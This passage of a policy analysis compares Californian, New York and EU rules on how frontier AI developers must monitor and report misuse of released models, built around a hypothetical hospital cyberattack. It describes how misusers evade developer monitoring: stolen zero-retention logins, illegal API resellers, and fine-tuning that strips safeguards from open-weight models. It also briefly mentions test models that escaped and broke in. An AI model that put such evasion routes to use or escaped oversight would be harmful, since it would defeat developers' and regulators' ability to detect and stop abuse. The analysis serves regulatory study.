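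Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would turn SB 53 into the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Its other co-sponsors are Encode AI and the Secure AI Project (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). According to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026), the bill would place outside evaluators in the major companies and extend the rules to more developers and to model development.

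The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB* that AB 1 would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 computing operations, the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The bill would also count recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a catastrophic risk.

AB 1 would therefore cover misuse of some released models that SB 53 doesn't. A company whose biggest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train has no duty to report today. Under the new threshold, it would have to report if someone used its model's expert-level help to make a nerve agent that seriously injured 60 people. For the hospitals, the threshold matters less than how the final text treats cyberattacks that a person directs. If AB 1 keeps SB 53's condition on human oversight, the rule still won't cover an attack that a gang supervises itself.

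Senator Josh Becker's bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, mainly concerns the pace of AI development. It would require transparency and limit the share of computing power that companies can devote to AI research. Mowshowitz also lists minimum spending on safety and security, and a delay before companies can use new models for research. These controls would apply whether or not customers misused a model, so they would do little to reveal misuse. SB 27 also covers critical safety incidents, but it would help with the hospital attack only if it required reports on attacks that people direct.

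Mowshowitz endorses both bills but expects legislators to fix technical problems in AB 1. He writes that a bill like SB 27 would have seemed too risky a year earlier.

### The case for a narrow threshold

A high threshold is easier to justify on practical grounds for misuse than for escaped test models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed only a handful of break-ins by such models in the summer of 2026, and Cal OES could have read a report on each. Criminals try to misuse released models far more often. Suppose six developers each banned 1,000 accounts a month for attempted hacking and had to report each ban. At half an hour per report, Cal OES would need about 19 full-time employees to read them, and most of the reports would describe failed attempts.

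Developers would also struggle to know what to report. Thomas McClellan of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, told the August hearing that it would be very difficult to identify which attacks came through a frontier model. A broad duty to report harm might therefore lead to many reports based on guesswork.

In 2025, Reason Foundation worried that even the reports SB 53 already requires could become a formality that "buries insights into true risks". It preferred rules built around demonstrated risks to rules built around hypothetical ones. Since then, the rule has missed a documented hack, and the July attack has demonstrated one of the risks. The concern about paperwork still applies, particularly to the small companies that a lower computing threshold would cover. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, similarly said of OpenAI's request that OpenAI's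 competitors might not be able to absorb the costs as easily.

Supporters of a narrow rule can also cite the July hack, which the public learned of within days although no law required anyone to disclose it. Even Bauer-Kahan said the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than what SB 53 would have produced. But OpenAI came forward only after the victim announced the breach, and it limited what the outside investigators could examine. A hospital might never discover that a criminal had used a model against it, and then nobody outside the developer would know there was anything to disclose.

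These arguments justify leaving out failed attempts and petty fraud, but they don't justify a threshold of more than 50 casualties. California could require reports only on successful break-ins to which a model materially contributed. That would cover the July hack and the attack on the hospitals without requiring a report for every banned account.

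## Why the laws ask for more before release than after it

Legislators narrowed California's reporting rule in the last weeks before passing SB 53. The act now requires developers to provide far more information when they release a model than they must later provide about how people use it. New York and Illinois copied this balance. The EU's rules give more weight to the period after release.

### Counting the duties

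SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The text of the act in AGORA's archive lists eleven items for this report. Seven are basic facts about the model and its developer, and four are summaries of the risk assessments and related steps. None covers how people have used the developer's earlier models.

The frontier AI framework also emphasizes work before release. Of its ten compulsory topics, five mostly concern this work: setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, reviewing both before deciding to deploy, using outside assessors and protecting unreleased model weights. Three deal with the framework's standards, updates and governance, and one with the company's internal use of its models. Only one, identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, mainly concerns what happens after release.

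Several other duties continue after release, so counting duties makes the act look more evenly split before and after release than it is. A large developer must review its framework every year and keep Cal OES informed of the risks from internal use, but it could do both without reading any customer conversations.

| | Due before or at release | Continues after release | Continuing duties that depend on customers' use |
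|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large developers | Transparency report, including summaries of risk assessments | Framework reviews; summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Incident reports |
| RAISE Act, large developers | Nearly the same | Nearly the same, plus registration with the state | Incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Full risk assessment, safeguards and Model Report | Monitoring; lighter tests; updated Model Reports; incident reports | Monitoring; incident reports; updates when use changes materially |

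The state laws mostly require documents rather than particular tests, so the imbalance is in what companies must disclose. The public learns something about how a company assessed its model, but much less about what criminals did with it.

### How the two kinds of duty differ

Before release, evidence of misuse comes from tests and forecasts. Testers can find out whether a model writes working intrusion code, but they have to guess who will ask for it and how. After release, the developer's logs contain the hospital gang's requests, including the trick the gang used to get past the safeguards.

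Deadlines are also easier to set before release. A developer chooses its release date, so a law can require a document by that day. Misuse might begin an hour after release or two years later, so a law on misuse needs either another trigger, such as the discovery of an incident, or a continuous duty.

If tests before release reveal a danger, the developer can delay the model or add safeguards before anyone is hurt. If a gang uses the released model to attack a hospital, the developer can close the gang's accounts and retrain the model, but by then the hospital has already turned ambulances away. Withdrawing a released model also disrupts lawful customers who have built products on it, so companies and regulators are slower to do it.

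Finally, the relevant information is more scattered after release. Before release, the company holds nearly all of it, and outside evaluators can repeat the tests if the company gives them access. After an attack, the developer has the conversations, the hospitals know what damage they suffered, and the police may know who the attackers are. Somebody has to combine what they know, which makes a reporting duty more useful but also harder to write.

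### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, the Californian bill that preceded SB 53, would have imposed much heavier duties than SB 53 before release and somewhat heavier ones after it. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have had to secure a model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol before they began to train it. Before release, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and record the results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

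After release, developers would have had to re-evaluate their safeguards every year, hire an outside auditor and submit a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. They would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, meaning an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, including theft of model weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls or unauthorised use of the model.

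Critical harm included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure if a model provided "precise instructions" for the attack. An attack could meet this definition even if a person directed it. The hospital attack would arguably have been reportable because it showed that criminals could get such help from the model.

Before release, developers would have had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. After release, better tracing would have made it harder for a company to avoid reporting misuse by not looking for it. SB 53 contains no such duty.

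In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions. He didn't criticise the incident reports.

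These objections help explain why the ban on risky releases didn't return in SB 53, but they don't explain the narrow reporting rule. If anything, the remark about high-risk environments supports paying more attention to how people use models, although Newsom seems to have been thinking more of sensitive lawful uses than of crime.

### What the California Report recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment to lead a report on how the state should govern AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) devoted a chapter to "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine for collecting reports of harm from products already in use. They wrote that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, and that reports can reveal dangers regulators hadn't thought to list.

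The state's advisers did consider the period after release, but they recommended starting with a "tightly defined set of harms" because broad criteria in other fields had buried useful reports among trivial ones. They also recommended reviewing the criteria regularly, and suggested that lawmakers consider letting agencies expand them. SB 53 starts with a narrow definition, but only a new law can widen it.

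The report also suggested that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tested enough before release and published a summary of the results. The legislature didn't adopt this idea. Under such an exemption, a company whose tests had missed a danger wouldn't have to report the harm that followed, even though the government would need a report most in that case.

Incident reporting was also attractive because of its cost. Bommasani and colleagues describe it as relatively cheap for the government because it is passive, so an agency waits for reports instead of monitoring companies continuously. But in the same chapter they warn that compliance is low even with some mandatory systems, such as those for reactions to vaccines, and add that companies must be "equipped to monitor for the reportable event". SB 53 created a passive system without requiring developers to equip themselves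 for this monitoring.

### How SB 53's incident rule shrank

The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, when the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, added the rules for frontier developers in July (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) summarises the July text, which had a broader incident rule than the final act.

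| | July 2025 version | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Cyberattacks | Model conducts or assists in the attack | Model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
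| What counts as one event | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "single incident" |

The changes to the rows on cyberattacks and single events matter most for misuse. Suppose a gang uses a model to help with a cyberattack on a hospital group, directing every step itself, and 120 patients are seriously injured. The developer would have had to report this under the July text, because the model assisted in a cyberattack and the harm was above the threshold, but wouldn't have to under the final act. The July text would also have made it fairly clear that a year of automated romance scams counts as one event, because a long fraud is a "scheme" or "course of conduct".

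The July version also required developers to describe how they would "monitor" critical safety incidents, whom they would notify and how quickly. The final act refers only to "identifying and responding to" such incidents. Dropping "monitor" may matter little, since a company can hardly identify incidents without some monitoring. The loss of the notification timetable matters more, because a published timetable would have given the attorney general something specific to enforce.

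Amendments dated 5 September made most of these cuts. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters that the bill went back to the committee on 11 September because the Assembly had substantially amended it on the floor. The Assembly passed it the next day. The committee's analysis for that hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), notes that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions.

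The amendments also weakened other parts of the bill. Legislators dropped the outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and a plan, agreed in July, for developers to tell the state when a model first crossed certain capability thresholds. They kept the framework and the transparency report in recognisable form, but narrowed the incident rule so that it excludes most of the misuse it would have covered.

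### The first RAISE bill

New York's legislature passed a broader incident rule in June 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* explains that a "safety incident" included events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage). Some near misses would have qualified. Large developers would also have had to review their safety protocols every year and pay for an independent audit.

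Governor Hochul agreed with lawmakers to replace most of this with California's approach. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, and that the bill's sponsors had wanted stronger rules. The changes also removed the requirement that developers publish their safety plans before releasing a model.

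New York thus largely adopted California's compromise. Newsom had described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and Hochul said the two laws together created a "unified benchmark". A definition that California's legislators narrowed in a few weeks now limits reporting in three states.

### Which explanations the record supports

The best-documented explanation is that legislators based the requirements on what companies already did. SB 53's findings describe frontier AI frameworks as an existing industry practice that the act makes mandatory. Wiener presented the bill as codifying voluntary commitments to test models and adopt safety protocols. In Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), Bauer-Kahan says developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and will then have to follow them.

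The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, also called its requirements minimal compared with what companies were already doing. Its letter is reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices it already followed. Companies designed their frameworks largely to decide whether a new model was safe enough to release, so a law based on them was likely to have the same focus. But by March 2025 Anthropic was also publishing reports on misuse it had caught, and legislators could have made that practice compulsory too.

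Lobbying explains part of the result. According to the committee's September analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", and the incident definition was among the changes. But the industry objected to duties at release as well as after it. The Chamber of Progress, a trade association, attacked the transparency reports due at release, arguing that they could expose business strategies and weaknesses in models. Three other groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected to the quarterly summaries and the penalties, and wanted more flexibility on the 15-day deadline.

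In Europe, the industry did oppose monitoring directly. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register on the second draft of the Code of Practice, asked the drafters to limit monitoring after release. It proposed that model providers need only receive reports from the businesses that use their models, investigate those reports and act on them as appropriate. That would have replaced an active monitoring duty with something close to a duty to act only once providers know of a problem. The final Code kept the monitoring duty.

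Checking documents also costs less than checking conduct. Anyone can check a company's website for the transparency report on release day. According to the committee's July analysis, outside experts can also verify a developer's claims by testing its model against the thresholds it published. For an earlier version of SB 53, California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to review incident reports and enforce the law. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate in the billions of dollars over ten years for the federal system of mandatory cyber-incident reports. These figures make cost a plausible reason for asking for more before release, but the legislative analyses don't show that it was the deciding one.

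There is only indirect support for the idea that release is a clear point at which to apply legal requirements. SB 53 ties its transparency report to deployment, and the California Report observes that a model's effects can't be measured until people use it. However, the California Report makes this point about which developers a law should cover, not about whether they should monitor their users.

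Legislators worried about irreversible harm. The July analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warning that waiting for stronger evidence could "make mitigation impossible". Newsom wrote in his veto message that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe. This worry explains why the laws have duties before release, but not why the duties after release are so limited.

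Privacy has the least support as an explanation for the American laws. The California Report says privacy could be a problem if companies had to disclose detailed usage data, but not for most of the information it recommends publishing. The industry letters in the September analyses concentrate on trade secrets and security, not user privacy. The European industry paper did raise privacy as a reason to limit monitoring.

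### The federal pull towards testing

President Trump's June 2026 executive order adds to the emphasis on testing. Under it, the federal government seeks voluntary access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order came after California and New York had settled their laws, so it can't have shaped them, but it could influence what companies and states do next. A developer that expects government testers will put staff and money into preparing for them.

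Government testers may know about threats that a company doesn't, and they could find a weakness while it is still easy to fix. But a model under review has no ordinary customers yet, so the testers can't observe how criminals use it. They could design better tests if they knew how criminals had misused earlier models. They would depend on companies to volunteer most of that information, because the state laws require so few reports.

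### The case for evidence from use

Tests are poor at finding rare failures. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and testers make *n* independent attempts, the chance that they see at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a safeguard against hacking requests fails once in 100,000 attempts, a developer who tests it 5,000 times has only about a 5% chance of seeing it fail. If criminals then send the released model 10 million such requests in a year, they can expect about 100 successes. Criminals also learn from each other and repeat whatever works, which makes the tests even less representative of actual misuse.

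Other industries deal with this by collecting evidence once products are in use. The United States has reporting systems for vaccine side effects, car defects and aviation safety problems, even though regulators also require testing. Bommasani and colleagues cite these systems as precedents and warn that people may mistake pre-release test results for assurances that a model is safe.

Some of the industry's arguments also support more incident reporting. The Chamber of Progress complained that companies could face investigation over "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". It didn't ask for this reporting, but records of actual misuse would address its complaint most directly by showing which risks are hypothetical and which are not. Legislators could then drop requirements that turned out to be unnecessary.

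The main reply is that evidence from use can arrive too late. A state can learn from the first hundred cases of fraud and adjust its rules, but the first successful biological attack might kill thousands of people. For such weapons, regulators have to rely on tests and expert judgment rather than wait for a record of real attacks. The California Report takes a similar view of evidence in general, counting simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm.

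This is a strong argument for testing models that could help with biological or chemical weapons. It is weaker for cyberattacks and fraud, where smaller cases are common and can warn of larger ones. It also doesn't justify weak duties after release, because monitoring can detect misuse before it causes harm. Someone trying to make a nerve agent might spend several weeks asking a model for help before producing anything. A developer that reads the flagged conversations during those weeks can close the account and call the police.

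## Where a developer cannot see how its model is used

A developer can read a flagged conversation only if it has a record of it, which depends on how the user reached the model. The hospital gang opened an ordinary paid account, which is the easiest case for the developer. But the gang could also have used the model through a cloud company, through another firm's product, or with a stolen login from a bank whose contract stops the developer from keeping records. If the developer had published the model's weights, the gang could have downloaded them and had no further contact with the developer.

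### The developer's own app and programming interface

Developers' records of use are fullest for their own chatbots. Anthropic, for example, retains its consumer customers' prompts and the model's answers. The European duty to monitor is also clearest for these chatbots, because signatories of the Code of Practice must monitor their models inside their own products.

Many businesses instead connect their software to the model through an application programming interface (API). The developer still receives every request but may not know who wrote it. If a firm's customer service tool sends a million requests a day, they can all arrive under the firm's account. The Code's rule about a provider's own products doesn't cover this tool, although the general duty to carry out "appropriate" monitoring still applies.

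Some criminals hide behind other people's accounts. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September and partly blames "illegal API resellers". A developer that catches a reseller can close the account but may never identify the reseller's customers.

### Cloud resellers

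Cloud companies such as Google and Amazon also sell access to other developers' models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat this as one way of placing a model on the market. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The company that developed the model and offers it under its own name is the provider, so a cloud company that resells the model has no duty under Article 55 to monitor it. The state laws likewise require a frontier developer to report only incidents involving its own models.

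But the reseller may have the logs, so what the developer can see depends on contracts. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and several OpenAI models. Both Google and the models' developers use automated tools to look for abuse. Customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share this data with Anthropic.

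For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only if its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and keeps them for up to 90 days. By default, it exempts customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement from this logging. If an employee of one of these customers misused a model, Google would therefore have less evidence of it than if someone on the standard online terms did the same.

### Customers with no-retention agreements

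Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has processed a request. Automated filters can still check each exchange as it happens, but they can't compare it with earlier ones. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a security professional, but together they might indicate a planned attack.

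Anthropic and OpenAI have responded differently. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and responses for at least 30 days by default for its most capable models, on every cloud platform that offers them, according to its *Covered Models*. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Anthropic predicted the policy "will be unpopular" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI announced in August that it would continue to offer zero data retention.

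Anthropic has since softened its rule by temporarily letting eligible customers use several of the models with zero retention while it introduces a new monitoring system. It says it made the change because customers in regulated industries found retention difficult. Neither the Code nor the state laws set a minimum retention period for ordinary conversations, so a developer that keeps them risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

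American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible examples for manual review, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Lawmakers could require similar exceptions for suspected weapons work or serious cyberattacks, but the incident reporting laws don't contain any.

### What privacy law allows, and how developers try to work within it

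The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows monitoring, but a provider must have a legal basis for it, collect no more personal data than it needs, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. A legal duty can serve as the basis, but Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't expressly require providers to log conversations. Most providers would probably rely instead on their legitimate interest in preventing abuse. Under the regulation's recitals, fraud prevention counts as a legitimate interest. A provider must still weigh that interest against its users' privacy, and would struggle to justify keeping everyone's conversations for years in case one turned out to matter.

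Information about a person's health, religion or sex life has stronger protection, and legitimate interest alone isn't enough to process it. A provider that scans every conversation will process some of this information. A developer also often handles data on behalf of a business customer and must follow the customer's instructions, so their contract must allow any search for misuse.

The Code leaves these conflicts to other laws. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, even the five-year retention period for incident documentation applies "without prejudice" to other EU law, so a provider can't rely on the Code alone to justify keeping everything.

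Developers are trying to reduce the conflict by using software to compare conversations that their staff can't read. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store conversation records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated tools search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins and send any warnings directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic says none of its employees need to review the conversations.

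OpenAI's system also prevents its staff from seeing the content of conversations, but it sends the company a warning that gives only the type of activity and its severity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI can use the warning to decide whether to act against the account, and customers can share the conversations if they want to appeal.

These systems should detect patterns that a filter checking one exchange at a time would miss, but they are less helpful for reporting. Suppose the hospital gang stole a bank employee's login and OpenAI received a warning of severe cyber misuse. OpenAI wouldn't learn from the warning which organisation the gang had attacked or whether anyone was hurt, so the warning probably wouldn't start the reporting period in any state. In Europe, it might support a reasonable suspicion if news of the attack came out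 in the same week. But OpenAI would need the bank's help to explain in its full report how the gang had got past the safeguards, and these laws don't require the bank to cooperate.

### Products built by other companies

When a software firm builds a product on someone else's model, the Commission's guidelines treat the firm as the provider of the product and the developer as the provider of the model. The developer keeps its duties under Article 55, though the firm may know far more about the product's users. The Code calls for the two to cooperate, which may include agreements to share information about risks. It also requires the developer to make it easier for the firm to report incidents, but it doesn't require the firm to report any.

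If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution and use, but another firm sells a product containing the model there, the Commission treats that firm, rather than the developer, as the model's provider. For a systemic-risk model, the firm would then have to assess the model's risks and report serious incidents, even though it didn't train the model.

### Downloadable weights

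Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model without the developer. While a developer hosts a model, it can take steps such as monitoring usage, investigating abuse, updating safeguards and revoking access, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that nobody can recall all existing copies.

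People commonly remove the safeguards from models they download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned, or trained further, specifically to disable safeguards. Licences offer little protection. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that common permissive licences leave little room to restrict use, and a criminal would ignore any restrictions.

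Developers' limited view of how their models are used matters more as open models catch up with closed ones. The International AI Safety Report estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that by July, open models were approaching the cybersecurity abilities of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models. This gives attackers more options outside monitored services. The British cyber agency links the rise in attacks to illegal resellers and "cheap, capable open models". It also says the tools give typical attackers no new abilities, so for now they seem mainly to make familiar attacks faster and cheaper.

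Developers' threat reports will miss most misuse of open models. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid monitoring. However, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

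A developer of open weights can still search malware samples, forums and model repositories, and can take reports from users, security firms and the police. If it also sells the model through its own API, it can learn from what people attempt there. Bommasani and colleagues suggest collecting information from distribution channels instead of focusing on developers. Companies that host downloads could count them and identify popular modified versions, but they couldn't see what people do with a copy on their own machines.

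#### How the EU Code applies

Article 55 applies to open models with systemic risk, which the EU's exemptions for open-source models don't cover. Uploading such a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that its provider must report incidents, like the provider of any other model with systemic risk.

The Code's most useful rules for open weights apply before release. Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the provider distributes the model, including against fine-tuning attacks. The Code suggests withholding the weights at first as one possible safeguard. After release, the provider must restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its risks become unacceptable, but people can keep using the copies they have already downloaded.

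A provider could argue that its monitoring duty ends once it stops offering the model for download, because the Code defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the provider retires the model "from being made available on the market". The argument is weaker for serious incidents, which signatories must track and report throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission's guidelines say that this lifecycle includes the model's use.

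If police found a modified open model on the hospital gang's server eight months after the attack and told the model's developer, a developer that had signed the Code would have to report the attack within days. It would have no conversations of its own to analyse and no account to close. It might have trouble showing that it had "resolved" the incident, since that requires corrective measures to reduce the related risks. Safer future models or better defensive tools might count, but the Code doesn't give examples for open-weight models.

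#### How the state laws apply

The New York State Senate's text defines deploying a model as making it available to others for purposes that include modifying and copying it. Publishing the weights of a new frontier model therefore requires a transparency report, just as selling access does. The law doesn't exempt open models from incident reporting.

Most of the reporting rule is hard to apply to developers who let everyone download their model's weights. Unauthorised access to those weights can hardly occur, and the framework's cybersecurity requirement covers only unreleased weights. The catastrophic-risk clause still applies, but the developer would usually learn of an incident from the police or the press.

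### When another company modifies the model

In Europe, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modification must take more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the new provider takes on the Article 55 duties for its version.

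Suppose a developer trains an open model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Under the guidelines' one-third test, another company would become a provider only if it used more than 10^26 operations to modify the model. Fine-tuning that strips out the safeguards might take 10^21, a hundred-thousandth of that threshold. The guidelines call the test only "indicative", so a regulator could argue that removing safeguards changes the systemic risk significantly, however little computing it takes. But the Commission's FAQ describes the test as the point at which a company that modifies a model becomes a provider, which makes this argument difficult.

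If a company modifying a systemic-risk model can't be expected to know how much compute was used to train the original and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A modification that used 5 × 10^24 operations would then make the company a provider, even though that is far below the ordinary threshold for the model in the example.

A developer that publishes its model's weights remains responsible for its own model when someone else makes a small modification. The guidelines move duties to those who make large modifications, partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. But a developer can foresee that people will remove safeguards with a little fine-tuning, so it should account for this before publishing.

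The state laws have no one-third test. New York counts the computing power used for both original training and later modifications when deciding whether a model is a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so a company that lightly modifies another developer's frontier model probably isn't covered, even though the model is.

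The definitions could leave a model with no responsible developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The total is above 10^26, so the new version appears to be a frontier model, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer because neither used enough computing power alone. The EU would presume the original to be a systemic-risk model, but the second company would not meet the one-third test.

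New York law also leaves unclear whether the original developer must report an incident involving a version that someone else modified. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul wrote when she signed the RAISE Act that a report on such an incident, "if any", could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. This suggests that she expected developers to report at least some of these incidents. The amendment's reporting section doesn't mention modified versions, but it covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, which may be broad enough to include them.

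### Which channels the duties cover in practice

If the hospitals were in the EU and the developer had signed the Code, the chance of a report would depend heavily on how the gang got access to the model. The table assumes a systemic-risk model and an attack serious enough to report.

| How the gang used the model | Who has the conversations | Chance that the developer finds and reports the attack |
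|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The developer | Good, if it keeps and searches its logs |
| Ordinary API account | Usually the developer | Fairly good, but the user may be hard to identify |
| Cloud reseller | The reseller, the developer or both | Depends on whether they share logs |
| Stolen login of a customer with zero retention | The customer or nobody | Low, unless the customer investigates and tells the developer |
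| Another company's product | Often both companies, for a hosted model | Moderate, if the product company cooperates |
| Downloaded weights | The gang | Low, unless police or researchers identify the model |

The European duties therefore work best when a developer hosts the model and can examine its records. For open-weight models, they mainly affect the decision to publish, because a provider can monitor public sources diligently and still never learn about an attack. The state reporting laws cover even less, since their definitions exclude an attack that a gang directs itself, however it accesses the model. Stricter monitoring of hosted models may also drive some criminals to open ones, which would be somewhat less capable but would let them avoid the developer's monitoring.

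## Who can investigate and punish a failure to monitor or report

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models through the AI Office. In California, New York and Illinois, the state attorney general enforces the incident-reporting rules. The Commission can demand records from a provider without evidence of a violation, and its fines rise with the provider's turnover. An attorney general usually needs a reason to suspect a violation before demanding records, and then has to sue for penalties that are small for a frontier AI company.

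### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use four main powers over providers of general-purpose models.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documents a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This is probably its most useful power against a provider that fails to monitor. If the Commission suspected that a provider never searched its logs after the hospital attack, it could ask how many conversations the provider's classifiers examined that month, how many of those a person read, and when staff first connected the model with the attack. The Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer, even if it establishes no other violation.

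Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, either when a provider's documents aren't enough to assess compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can request access to the model through an API or other means, including source code. An evaluation would add little to a case about a missing report, because testing could show whether the model still helps with ransomware but not who asked for such help in the past or whether the provider noticed.

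Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that ignores the request. Before making a request, it can discuss the problem with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. In the act's original text, the clause on measures to achieve compliance mentions Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but not Article 55. The Commission might therefore struggle to use that clause to demand better monitoring, though it could still fine the provider for violating Article 55.

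The fourth power is to impose fines, which Article 101 caps at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. The violation must be intentional or negligent, which would be easy to show if a provider had never set up any monitoring. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

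### When a signatory breaks the Code

The Code of Practice is voluntary, so the Commission can fine a signatory only for violating the AI Act itself. But breaking a commitment in the code can be good evidence of a violation.

Suppose a signatory learns on 1 March that criminals used its model in a serious cybersecurity breach but does not send its initial report until 9 March, missing the Code's five-day deadline. To fine it for lateness, the Commission would have to show that eight days was an "undue delay" under Article 55. The signatory would struggle to defend the delay because it had already accepted that five days is normally enough.

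A company that hasn't signed the Code and reports the same breach on 9 March has missed no fixed deadline, but the AI Office would probably still compare its procedure with the Code's five-day deadline. The Commission's guidelines suggest that such companies carry out a gap analysis, comparing their measures with those in the Code. Companies that don't sign have more freedom in how they monitor, but the guidelines warn that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

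So far the Commission has mainly asked for information, through formal requests in August 2026 and later inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic. As of early December, no fine for failing to monitor or report, and no order to withdraw a model, was publicly known. Four months is too short to judge how strict the AI Office will be, because it has to gather evidence and hear the provider before it can fine anyone.

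### State penalties and who can sue

All three state laws set a maximum penalty for each violation, and New York and Illinois triple it for repeat violations.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
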